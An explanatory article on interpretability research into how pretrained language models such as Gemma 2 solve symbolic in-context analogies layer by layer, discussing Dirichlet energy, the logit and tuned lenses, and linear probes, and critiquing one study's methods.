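# How pretrained language models compute in-context analogies, layer by layer

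## What is an in-context analogy, and what happens inside a model that answers one?

An analogy matches the parts of two situations according to the relations within each. An in-context analogy is an analogy puzzle whose prompt (the text a language model reads before it predicts what comes next) contains all the facts needed to solve it. The prompt lists the relations among a few made-up symbols, lists the same relations among a few others, and ends with a question about which symbol in the second set corresponds to a given symbol in the first. Because a language model processes text in successive layers, researchers can examine its internal state after each one and find the layer where the answer first appears.

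Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, did this mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models. Their main prompt is a single line. Its first part states the relations, two for each set of symbols:

```
<e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>a<e4>, <e6>b<e7>.
```

The rest of the line, which follows directly, leads up to the question:

```
<e1>~<e6>, <e3>~<e
```

Each symbol in angle brackets is an entity. The letters a and b name relations, so the start of the line means "e1 has relation a to e2". The tilde marks a correspondence between the two sets. The text stops partway through the last entity, and the model has to supply the one missing digit, which is 7.

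A person solving this by hand can start from e3, the entity in question, which the prompt introduces as the one that e1 reaches by relation b. The match between e1 and e6 is given in the prompt, so following relation b from e6 leads to the answer, e7. The entities e2 and e4 correspond in the same way, through relation a, but that pair isn't needed to answer the question.

### A match of roles

The symbols e3 and e7 correspond because they hold the same position in a pattern, although e3 resembles e7 no more than it resembles e4. Psychologists have long treated this kind of correspondence as the defining feature of analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separated attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). In her account, an analogy carries over the relations and drops the attributes.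 Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. In her arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Minegishi and colleagues also use the atom and the solar system, and match the sun with the proton because of what each does in its own system, regardless of how the two look.

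The definition has barely changed in four decades. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes a similarity in which "the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements", and each element is paired with exactly one other. She also notes that people map more easily when corresponding objects look alike, and less easily when objects that don't correspond look alike, so the choice of symbols matters. The prompt above has neither kind of resemblance.

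This is still a thin analogy, because the model only has to align roles. In Gentner's theory, much of making an analogy is choosing which relations to carry over. When we compare the solar system to an atom, "more massive than" carries over from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron, but "hotter than" doesn't, because only the first belongs to the connected system of forces and motions that makes the comparison worth drawing. The prompt has two unconnected relations and both carry over, so the model has nothing to choose. It also doesn't have to recall a useful comparison from memory, which people often fail to do.

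Some machine-learning papers use the same terms for a different inference. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) defines an analogical argument as inferring that two things that share several properties probably share another. That inference depends on resemblance between the entities, which the prompt here is designed to exclude.

Minegishi and colleagues borrow their own term for the mapping from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. In their usage a category is a set of entities together with the relations among them, and a functor is a one-to-one mapping from one category to another that preserves those relations. If r(x, y) is the relation from x to y and F is the functor, then

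$$r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y)$$

for every related pair. In the prompt, F sends e1 to e6, e2 to e4 and e3 to e7. Relation a runs from e1 to e2, and it also runs from e6 to e4; relation b runs from e1 to e3, and from e6 to e7. The counterpart of an entity is simply where F sends it. (Mathematicians use "functor" more broadly: theirs need not be one-to-one, and it must also respect the way arrows chain together.)

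There are six ways to pair three entities with three others, and only one of them preserves both relations. A reader who already knew that the tilde meant "corresponds to" could therefore work out the whole functor from the first four statements. The fifth, that e1 corresponds to e6, mostly shows what the tilde means.

### Why the symbols are invented

The textbook analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman" is a poor test of whether a model compares relations, because a model trained on enough English can produce "woman" just from how often the word appears near the other three.

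Word vectors represent each word as a point in space. The classic way to solve an analogy with them treats it as a parallelogram. To complete "king is to queen as man is to ___", researchers take the vector for queen, subtract king, add man, and look for the nearest word. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this idea in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, but they also describe its weaknesses. The resulting point is often closest to one of the three words used in the sum, and the expected answer ranks first only after researchers exclude those words. More generally, the expected answer tends to follow from the similarity among the three given words, and the relation adds little.

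The behaviour of language models raises a similar doubt. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on a wide range of text-based analogy problems. Gentner describes the later controversy over whether the models had found the answers in their training data, and notes that Lewis and Mitchell found GPT-3 and GPT-4 substantially worse than humans on problems outside that data. A reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), concedes that a full account will have to examine internal mechanisms as well as behaviour.

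Invented symbols rule out the most obvious shortcut, which is recalling facts about the world, because no such fact makes e7 a better partner for e3 than e4. But a model could still use the numbers in the symbols. Minegishi and colleagues also tried a naive version of the prompt, with e1, e2 and e3 in one category and e4, e5 and e6 in the other. The smaller Gemma 2 model, with about two billion parameters, gave the right answer a probability of 0.71, but simply adding 3 also solves that version. In the main prompt, the differences between counterparts are 5, 2 and 4, so adding a fixed number doesn't work. The same model gave 7 a probability of 0.74 on that prompt, and the next most likely answer, 4, a probability of 0.08.

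The model did worse with two other notations. When the researchers wrote the relations as `<r12>` and `<r23>` and replaced the tilde with `<f>`, the model's top answer was 6, at 0.41, while the correct answer, 7, got 0.27. When they kept the tilde but removed the brackets and the letter e, 6 led again at 0.46 and 7 fell to 0.09. In both cases 6 is the digit that completed the previous correspondence. Minegishi and colleagues reasonably suspect leftover associations with the letters e, r and f in the first case, and the loss of clear entity markers in the second. The logical problem is the same in all three notations, but the model reliably solves it in only one, so it is doubtful that this small model has a general grasp of the puzzle. The main measurements use a notation in which it succeeds.

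### From prompt to prediction

Gemma 2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 256,000 entries, according to the developers' report, *Gemma 2* (2024). An entity such as `<e1>` takes several tokens, one each for the opening bracket, the letter, the digit and the closing bracket. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each vector has 2,304 numbers in the two-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in the nine-billion-parameter model.

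The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 in the smaller model and 42 in the larger. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what a layer does. An attention block gathers information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. Each block adds its output to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update at token position i in layer ℓ is

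$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, x_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. Gemma 2 uses the same set of numbers for the embedding and the unembedding. The prediction of 7 comes from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt.

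The attention formula stops at position i, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. When e3 first appears, the second category has not yet begun, so the hidden state there contains nothing about e7 at any layer. When e7 appears, the model can compare its role with that of e3, but the tilde and the final question come later. If the hidden states at these two mentions become similar, the question cannot have influenced that. The model can do work specific to finding the counterpart of e3 only from the second mention of e3 onward, at the end of the prompt. Attention has to bring the result to the last position, because that is where the model predicts the missing digit.

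Depth matters because a layer can use only the results of earlier computation. In the solution by hand, the last lookup (follow b from e6) needs the results of the two before it. A model that solved the analogy the same way would need attention in several successive layers, but it need not use this method.

Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices, and processing a prompt doesn't change them. Yet the model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case, which researchers call in-context learning. Gemma 2's weights don't contain the correspondence between e3 and e7. If the model represents that correspondence at all, it does so in its hidden states, which it computes again each time it processes the prompt.

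### Readable, computed, used

Minegishi and colleagues found that in the later layers of Gemma 2, the answer becomes readable at about the depth where the hidden states of counterparts move closer together. They liken this to changes in a small transformer over the course of training. These findings leave open whether Gemma 2 computes the answer in the same layers where an observer can read it, and whether it uses the geometry of the hidden states at all.

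The layer at which the answer first becomes readable depends on the method used to read it. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network to see which token comes out. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to pick out the answer from the hidden state. When Minegishi and colleagues compared the two on the larger Gemma 2 model, the probe typically found the answer at an earlier layer.

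Computation can happen earlier than either reading suggests. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information written to the residual stream stays there until a layer removes it, and different layers can store information in different directions of the same vector. Suppose that attention in layer 12 fetched the identity of e7 and stored it in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, and that layer 20 converted it into a score for the digit 7. The logit lens would show a jump at layer 20, eight layers after the model had computed the correspondence. To find layer 12, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by blocking attention there and checking whether the answer changes. Ferrando and colleagues accordingly treat decoding the contents of a representation and locating the causes of a prediction as separate branches of the field. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), a study of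 how models handle facts and counterfactuals, used a method from each, reading the residual stream through the unembedding matrix and altering a few attention values.

Even if the hidden states of e3 and e7 move closer together at, say, layer 18, this doesn't show that the model uses their closeness to find the answer. Later layers might rely on it to pick e7 over e4. Or it might be a by-product, with both vectors coming to include something like "reached by relation b" and no later layer using the resemblance. In the imaginary model above, layer 12 had already fetched the answer, so closeness that arose at layer 18 would have come too late to help find it. The direct test is to push the two vectors apart and see whether the model still answers 7. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims about mechanism rest mainly on correlations. They leave such edits to future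 work, along with activation patching, in which the experimenter swaps in a hidden state from another run.

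## What do the Dirichlet energy, the logit lens and a linear probe measure?

Minegishi and colleagues plot two measures at each layer of Gemma 2. The Dirichlet energy measures how close together the hidden states of counterparts are. The logit lens gives the probability the model would assign to the digit 7 if it skipped its remaining layers. For the larger model, they also use a linear probe to read the answer. They compute the energy from the entity tokens and apply the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, so the two curves describe different vectors even when they change at the same layer.

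### Dirichlet energy

The Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between points that a graph connects. Here the points are the entities' hidden states, and the graph connects each entity only to its counterpart. If A_ij is 1 when entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise, the energy after layer ℓ is

$$E^{\ell} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

where h_i is the hidden state of entity i. In the main prompt only three pairs contribute: e1 with e6, e2 with e4, and e3 with e7. Strictly, the sum includes each pair twice, once in each order, which doubles the total. The numbers below count each pair once. Because an entity takes several tokens, Minegishi and colleagues average the hidden states of those tokens to get one vector. They took the formula from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "In-Context Learning of Representations"),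 who had used it to study how a model represents a graph that it sees only as random walks.

The formula doesn't refer to the relations a and b. The researcher solves the analogy, writes the solution into A, and then measures how close the matched vectors are. The formula also leaves out the distances from e3 to the wrong answers, e4 and e6, so a low energy doesn't guarantee that e7 is the nearest of the three.

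Nor does a low energy show that a model could get from a source to its counterpart by adding a vector. Minegishi and colleagues describe the functor in their small transformer in just this way, as $e_t \approx e_s + f$, with the same f for every source entity. A made-up example in two dimensions separates this property from closeness. Put the first category at h1 = (0,0), h2 = (1,0) and h3 = (0,1), and place the second category in one of two ways:

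| Pair | Source | Counterpart, arrangement one | Squared distance | Counterpart, arrangement two | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e6 | (0,0) | (3,0) | 9 | (−1,0) | 1 |
| e2, e4 | (1,0) | (4,0) | 9 | (1,−1) | 1 |
| e3, e7 | (0,1) | (3,1) | 9 | (1,1) | 1 |
| Energy | | | 27 | | 3 |

In arrangement one, every counterpart lies exactly (3,0) away from its source. Someone who knows only that e1 corresponds to e6 can subtract e1 from e6, add the result to e3, and get exactly e7. In arrangement two, the same procedure gives the wrong answer, even though the energy is only a ninth as large. The step from e1 to e6 is (−1,0), and adding it to e3 gives (−1,1), which is closer to e6 than to e7.

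A little algebra shows why. Write d_k for the displacement from source to counterpart in pair k, and d̄ for the average of the three displacements. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \lVert d_k \rVert^2 = 3\,\lVert \bar d \rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lVert d_k - \bar d \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the size of the common offset, and the second is how much the pairs disagree about it. Arrangement one splits into 27 + 0, and arrangement two into 1/3 + 8/3. For "counterpart = source + f" to hold, the second term has to be small, while the first can be as large as it likes. The energy adds them together. When it falls, the pairs may have come to agree on an offset, or the offset they already agreed on may have shrunk. (The one exception is an energy of exactly zero. Then every counterpart coincides with its source and f is zero, but nothing in the vectors would tell e3 from e7.)

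So neither property implies the other, but Minegishi and colleagues call a falling energy "structural alignment" and treat it as what makes the addition possible. Two matching shapes, one shifted from the other, are arrangement one, which has the worse energy score.

### Parallelism

For the small transformer they also have a measure of the displacement itself, which they call parallelism:

$$\cos(h'_t - h_s,\; h_f) = \frac{(h'_t - h_s)\cdot h_f}{\lVert h'_t - h_s\rVert\,\lVert h_f\rVert}$$

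Here h_s is the source entity's vector in the embedding matrix, and h_f is the embedding of the functor token, the special symbol that has the same role as the tilde. The counterpart's vector, h'_t, comes from the unembedding matrix because the model uses that matrix to score possible answers. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the displacement points in the same direction as h_f.

High parallelism for all the pairs is therefore evidence of a shared displacement, because the same functor vector is used for every source. If the points in the table are used as both embeddings and unembeddings, arrangement one scores 1 on all three pairs with f = (3,0), while no choice of f gets the average above 1/3 in arrangement two. Parallelism doesn't depend on how close the categories are. Moving the second category in arrangement one from 3 units away to 300 would multiply the energy by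 10,000 and leave parallelism at 1.

The cosine ignores length. With f = (1,0), arrangement one still scores 1, although e3 + f is two units short of e7. High parallelism is therefore good evidence for a common direction, but weaker evidence that the sum equals the counterpart.

Minegishi and colleagues report the Dirichlet energy for Gemma 2 but not parallelism, and the energy curve alone can't show that the model adds a functor vector.

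### The logit lens

Written as a formula, the logit lens is

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

Norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector before the output step. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which produces scores called logits. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the analogy prompt, h is the hidden state at the last position, and the relevant probability is that of 7.

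As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the final hidden state equals the state at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it is exact at the last layer and becomes a rougher approximation at earlier layers.

The softmax also makes changes in the logit lens curve look more abrupt than they are. Suppose the score of the token 7 rises by 2 in each layer while the scores of all other tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 stay at 0. As the score rises from 8 to 10, 12, 14 and 16, the probability of 7 rises from about 1% to 8%, 39%, 82% and 97%. The curve appears to jump even though each layer adds the same amount to the score.

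The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using OpenAI's GPT-2. The intermediate guesses were mostly sensible and gradually approached the final prediction from layer to layer. In one example, as in the analogy prompt, the answer had to come from the text itself. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens only in the very last layers. Late appearance in the lens is therefore not specific to analogy, since copying can also produce it.

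The post also explains how the logit lens could fail completely. If every layer rotated its vectors arbitrarily and later layers accounted for the rotation, the model would hold the same information and make the same predictions as before. But multiplying its intermediate vectors by the unembedding matrix would give nonsense, because the information would lie along different directions, in another basis. In real transformers, each layer only adds to the residual stream, which somewhat discourages such rotations but doesn't rule them out.

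Belrose and colleagues found that this problem occurs in practice. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is about the same size as the smaller Gemma 2, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. The lens was also biased towards some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

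For the analogy prompt, such a bias could raise or lower the probability of 7 at some layer even if the model has learned nothing about e7. Comparing 7 with the rival digits 4 and 6 at the same layer would be safer, since a general bias towards digits should affect all three.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate each hidden state before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}^{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(M_{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

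The matrix M_ℓ converts layer ℓ's basis to the one the output step uses, which would undo a rotation like the one in the thought experiment. The vector b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average. The researchers fit a separate M and b for each layer on ordinary text to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output is right, so training doesn't reward it for learning to solve problems that the model can't. Belrose and colleagues also tested the lens by finding the directions in the hidden state that most affected it and removing them from the model's own computation. Those directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

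Later work mostly supports the correction for early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) says it is well established that the logit lens fails there. In that study, the logit lens's top guesses in early layers were mostly uncommon tokens, probably just because the vocabulary has so many of them, while the tuned lens gave frequent tokens. The researchers checked whether the tuned lens's training had caused this pattern and concluded that it hadn't. In other analyses, the choice of lens can make little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no significant change, though this was an exploratory check with a single random seed.

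Even a perfect translation of a layer's state into tokens would not show whether the model uses that information. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. In the analogy prompt, for example, a layer could work out that e3 is the entity reached by relation b. This is an essential step towards the answer, but no single token expresses it.

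### Linear probes

Minegishi and colleagues checked the logit lens against a linear probe, not a tuned lens. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write such a probe as

$$q^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(W_{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + c_{\ell})$$

A linear probe resembles the logit lens, but the researcher trains W_ℓ and c_ℓ from scratch at each layer, using many hidden states labelled with the correct answer. W_ℓ has one row per possible answer. The probe still works if the basis changes between layers, because training finds whichever directions encode the answer at each layer. Researchers can also train a probe to detect properties that are not tokens, such as whether an entity was reached by relation a or b.

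A probe can find information that the model never uses, while the logit lens can miss information that the model has. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's prediction, but a probe is trained to produce the correct answer using any information in the hidden state. It might read an answer that the model has already computed, or it might work the answer out from ingredients that the model hasn't yet combined. In the second case, the probe would succeed at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes the answer. A probe can also succeed too late, if the model stores the answer in a form that no linear classifier can pick out, so we can't assume that the probe marks the earliest possible layer for the computation and the lens the latest.

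Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the representation it reads. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags follow no pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

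A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have learned almost any labelling. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though a linear probe that scores 71.2% on random tags is still memorising a lot.

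The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. A plot of probe accuracy against depth may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise the labels at each layer.

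Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching a state would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the analogy prompt, a control might assign each source entity a fixed random answer and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Minegishi and colleagues report no control task for their probe.

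Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, even though other evidence suggested it was highly selective. The paper attributes this to the faulty assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels. Hidden states do encode the word's identity, which determines its label in Hewitt and Liang's design, so a high control score can come partly from the hidden state.

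Control tasks can't establish that the model uses what a probe finds, however selective the probe is. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) includes a task close to analogy, which is to rank passages from Augustine's sermons by how closely they mirror a given passage in style and meaning. Probes on Llama 3 hidden states scored 0.93 out of 1, while Llama 3 models asked directly scored 0.17 to 0.18. The probes may have detected little more than each passage's position in the text. Mirrored passages usually stand near each other in a sermon, and ranking by distance alone, without a language model, scored 0.98. The direct questions presented the candidates in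 random order, which removed that clue, so the gap in scores may not mean that the models encode the answer and fail to use it.

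## What do the measurements show across the layers of Gemma 2 and Llama?

In both Gemma 2 models, the Dirichlet energy starts to fall in the later layers, and the logit lens probability of the correct digit rises sharply at about the same depth. Minegishi and colleagues found the same pattern with more entities in each category and with a Llama model. They conclude that the models progressively align the two categories as they compute the answer. The pattern appears in every plot, but the paper omits several details that affect how strongly the results support this conclusion.

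### The late change in Gemma 2

The researchers gave the main prompt to both Gemma 2 models, the smaller with 26 layers and the larger with 42, and took both measures at the output of every layer. This gives two curves for each model, with one point per layer.

They plot the curves without a table of values, and say only that the change happens in "the later layers". They are a little more specific about the smaller model, where the energy falls somewhere between layers 7 and 21, a span of 14 layers that makes up just over half the network. The probability curve has to end at about 0.74, because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's actual output. They give no comparable figures for the larger model.

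The researchers describe the fall in energy and the rise in probability as coinciding, so it is also unclear which comes first across the layers. If alignment makes the answer possible, the energy should fall before the probability rises, or at the same time. In their small transformer, the energy did fall first during training.

The logit lens also rises late on a task unrelated to analogies, which makes the coincidence less impressive. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the lens to study why models sometimes produce a word after being told not to. In a 28-layer model, the probability of the forbidden word stayed near zero for the first 22 layers and changed sharply in the last six. Any other quantity that changes near the end of a network will seem to change together with the lens readings.

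Relevant processing can happen in the early layers even where the curve is flat. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* examined the smaller Gemma 2 model on analogies written in words and reports features for analogies at layers 5, 8, 9 and 13. Features are recurring patterns of activation that researchers label by what they seem to represent. These ones may respond only to the phrase "X is to Y as Z is to", without working out any correspondence, but the model still detects that the text is an analogy well before layer 21.

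### The geometry at layers 7 and 21

Minegishi and colleagues also plotted the entities' hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the smaller model, the two categories are weakly aligned at layer 7 and clearly aligned at layer 21. Plots for every layer show that the alignment develops gradually and is strongest near the output.

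The energy measures how far apart counterparts are, and the plots also show how the points are arranged. If the lines from sources to counterparts are parallel and equally long, one category is a shifted copy of the other, as the vector-addition account requires. But the researchers don't report the lengths of those lines or the angles between them, so the case for alignment depends on how the plots look.

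With only three entities per category, each category forms a triangle in the plot, and some combination of stretching, rotating, flipping and shifting can turn any triangle into any other. Only a match by shifting alone would support $e_t \approx e_s + f$. The plot also shows only two of the five independent directions along which six points can vary, so two categories that line up in it may differ along the other three. PCA chooses new axes at each layer, so distances in the layer 7 plot aren't directly comparable with those in the layer 21 plot.

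Models also organise their hidden states in deeper layers when the prompt contains no analogy. Park and colleagues plotted the hidden states from every other layer of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed random walks on a grid, and the grid became clearly visible in the deeper layers. The plots from Gemma 2 may show the same general tendency to represent whatever structure the prompt contains.

### What goes into each energy value

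An entity such as `<e3>` enters the energy as the average of its four tokens' hidden states. Before the first layer, only the digit's vector differs between entities, and the vectors of the brackets and the letter cancel in the subtraction. If v_i is the embedding of entity i's digit, then

$$\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 = \left\lVert \frac{v_i - v_j}{4} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{16}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

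After the first layer, the brackets and letters differ too, because attention brings in information from earlier in the prompt. But the model reads from left to right, so at the opening bracket and the letter it hasn't yet read the digit. Half of each average therefore comes from positions where the model can at most predict which entity is coming. The energy mixes those predictions with what the model represents about the entity after reading its digit.

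Some entities also appear more than once in the main prompt. There, e1 and e6 each appear three times and e3 twice, while e2, e4 and e7 appear once. Minegishi and colleagues don't state which mention they used, or whether they averaged them. The choice matters a lot for e3, because the hidden state at its first mention can't contain anything about e7, the answer, while at its second mention the model could already be retrieving e7. If they measured the energy at the second mention, a fall might partly reflect this retrieval. If they used the first, a fall would have to come from information about the two entities' roles, or from e7's hidden state taking in information about e3.

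Their formula doesn't normalise the energy, and they don't mention normalising it for the pretrained models. If a layer halved every vector's length, the energy would drop to a quarter of its value even though the arrangement stayed the same. Park and colleagues, who supplied the formula, plotted a normalised energy for both of these Gemma 2 models and others.

There is also no control with unrelated pairs. Three entities in one category and three in the other make nine possible pairs, and the energy covers only the three correct ones. Measuring the other six, such as e3 with e4, would show whether counterparts in particular move together or all the entities do. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) made a more careful comparison, using prompts that each contained a random walk followed by a few worked examples. For each model and type of graph, the researchers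 ran 50 new prompts, computed a normalised energy separately for the tokens in the walk and those in the examples, and reported their ratio. For comparison, they did the same with representations of those tokens that carried no information from the prompt. A similar baseline for Gemma 2 would show how much of its energy depends on the prompt.

Minegishi and colleagues also don't state how many prompts lie behind each curve. They describe a single prompt for the main experiment. If the curves come from that prompt alone, they don't show how much the result depends on the choice of digits. Six different digits from 1 to 9 can fill the six places in 60,480 ways. The researchers tried other notations, including two in which the smaller model gave the wrong answer, but they report only its output probabilities for those. An energy curve for a prompt that the model gets wrong would be especially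 useful, because it would show whether the energy falls even when the model fails to find the counterpart.

### More entities, later peaks

To see whether the pattern survives in larger analogies, the researchers extended the prompt to four, five and seven entities per category. In the version with four, e1 has relations a, b and c to e2, e3 and e4, and e6 has the same three relations to e5, e7 and e8. The prompt then gives every correspondence except the last, which the model has to complete with 8:

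```
<e1>~<e6>, <e2>~<e5>, <e3>~<e7>, <e4>~<e
```

In all three versions, energy fell as performance rose. As the number of entities grew, performance peaked at a later layer. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that more complex analogies need deeper computation to align the categories.

The structure of the prompts gives little reason to expect this. Every relation in the first category starts from e1, so adding an entity adds another branch without lengthening any. Solving the four-entity version by hand takes the same three lookups as before: find the relation that leads to e4, find the partner of e1, and follow that relation from there. The seven-entity version also takes three. More entities may make each lookup harder, since there are more candidates to attend to, but they don't add steps. In the synthetic task, by contrast, every entity has a relation to every other, so seven entities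 would have 42 relations in each category, while the seven-entity prompt gives only six.

The longer prompts also differ from the main one in how many correspondences they give away and in the arithmetic between the symbols:

| Entities per category | Correspondences given | Differences between given partners | Difference for the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (main prompt) | 1 | 5 | 4 | e7 |
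| 4 | 3 | 5, 3, 4 | 4 | e8 |
| 5 | 4 | 6, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | e10 |
| 7 | 6 | 8, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | e14 |

In every longer version, the model can get the answer by repeating the last difference, or by adding one to the previous answer. The researchers had rejected the naive version of the main prompt because adding 3 solved it, and the longer prompts bring back a similar shortcut. With seven entities, the answers immediately before the question are e10, e11, e12 and e13, so a model that simply continues the count will answer e14. The later peak may therefore partly reflect a change of method. (The seven-entity prompt also uses the letter e as the name of a relation, although e already appears in every entity.)

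The token the model has to predict also changes. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so the next token is 7 in the main prompt, 8 with four entities, and 1 with five or seven. With seven entities, five of the seven possible counterparts begin with 1, so the probability of that token can't distinguish e14 from e10. Scoring an answer by its first token is common, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* does this with longer words, but it works poorly when the candidates share that token. Minegishi and colleagues don't explain how they scored the two-digit answers.

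Different tokens can settle at different depths even when the task is equally difficult. *LayerLens*, a technical report from the University at Buffalo, found a gap of 5.9 layers between the easiest and hardest parts of speech. That comparison used words, so it doesn't give the size of the effect for digits. Still, a shift of a few layers is weak evidence of deeper reasoning when the target token also changes.

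A later peak also need not mean a later start. Two curves could both start rising at layer 15, with one peaking at layer 20 and the other at layer 24. Minegishi and colleagues describe the shift once as a later peak and once as a later emergence of analogical reasoning, but only measurements of the onset would support the second description. A lens curve can also fall before the final layer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, when the model avoided the forbidden word, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell.

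The Llama experiment helps with one of these problems, the overlap between first digits. The researchers repeated the test with different numbers of entities and report the same qualitative trends as in Gemma 2. They cite the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which represent numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. If they used one of those models, 10 and 14 were each a single token, so overlapping first digits can't explain the trend. The arithmetic shortcut is still a possible explanation because the prompts follow the same pattern. The researchers also don't state which size of Llama they used. The models in that report have between 32 and 126 layers, so a "later" layer in Llama doesn't identify a particular depth.

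### The linear probe and "the layer" of the computation

Minegishi and colleagues checked whether the logit lens was missing information in earlier layers by training a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from the hidden states at each layer of the larger Gemma 2 model. The classifier's probability for the correct answer typically rose at earlier layers than the logit lens's, and both improved as the energy fell. The researchers take this to mean that the analogy becomes easier to decode linearly as the energy decreases.

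This comparison may not have used the symbol prompts. Training a probe takes many examples, and the researchers refer to "analogy questions" with a correct "option". That wording fits E-KAR, a benchmark of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language, on which they also tested the larger model. They don't name the dataset when they describe the probe, and they don't state which token position it read.

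They also don't describe testing the probe on questions left out of its training. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 numbers, and a linear classifier in that many dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 3,585 points, unless the points line up in some special way. A probe trained on 868 questions could therefore answer all of them correctly at every layer by memorising. The reported curve rises with depth, which suggests that the probe did more than memorise, but results on held-out questions would settle this.

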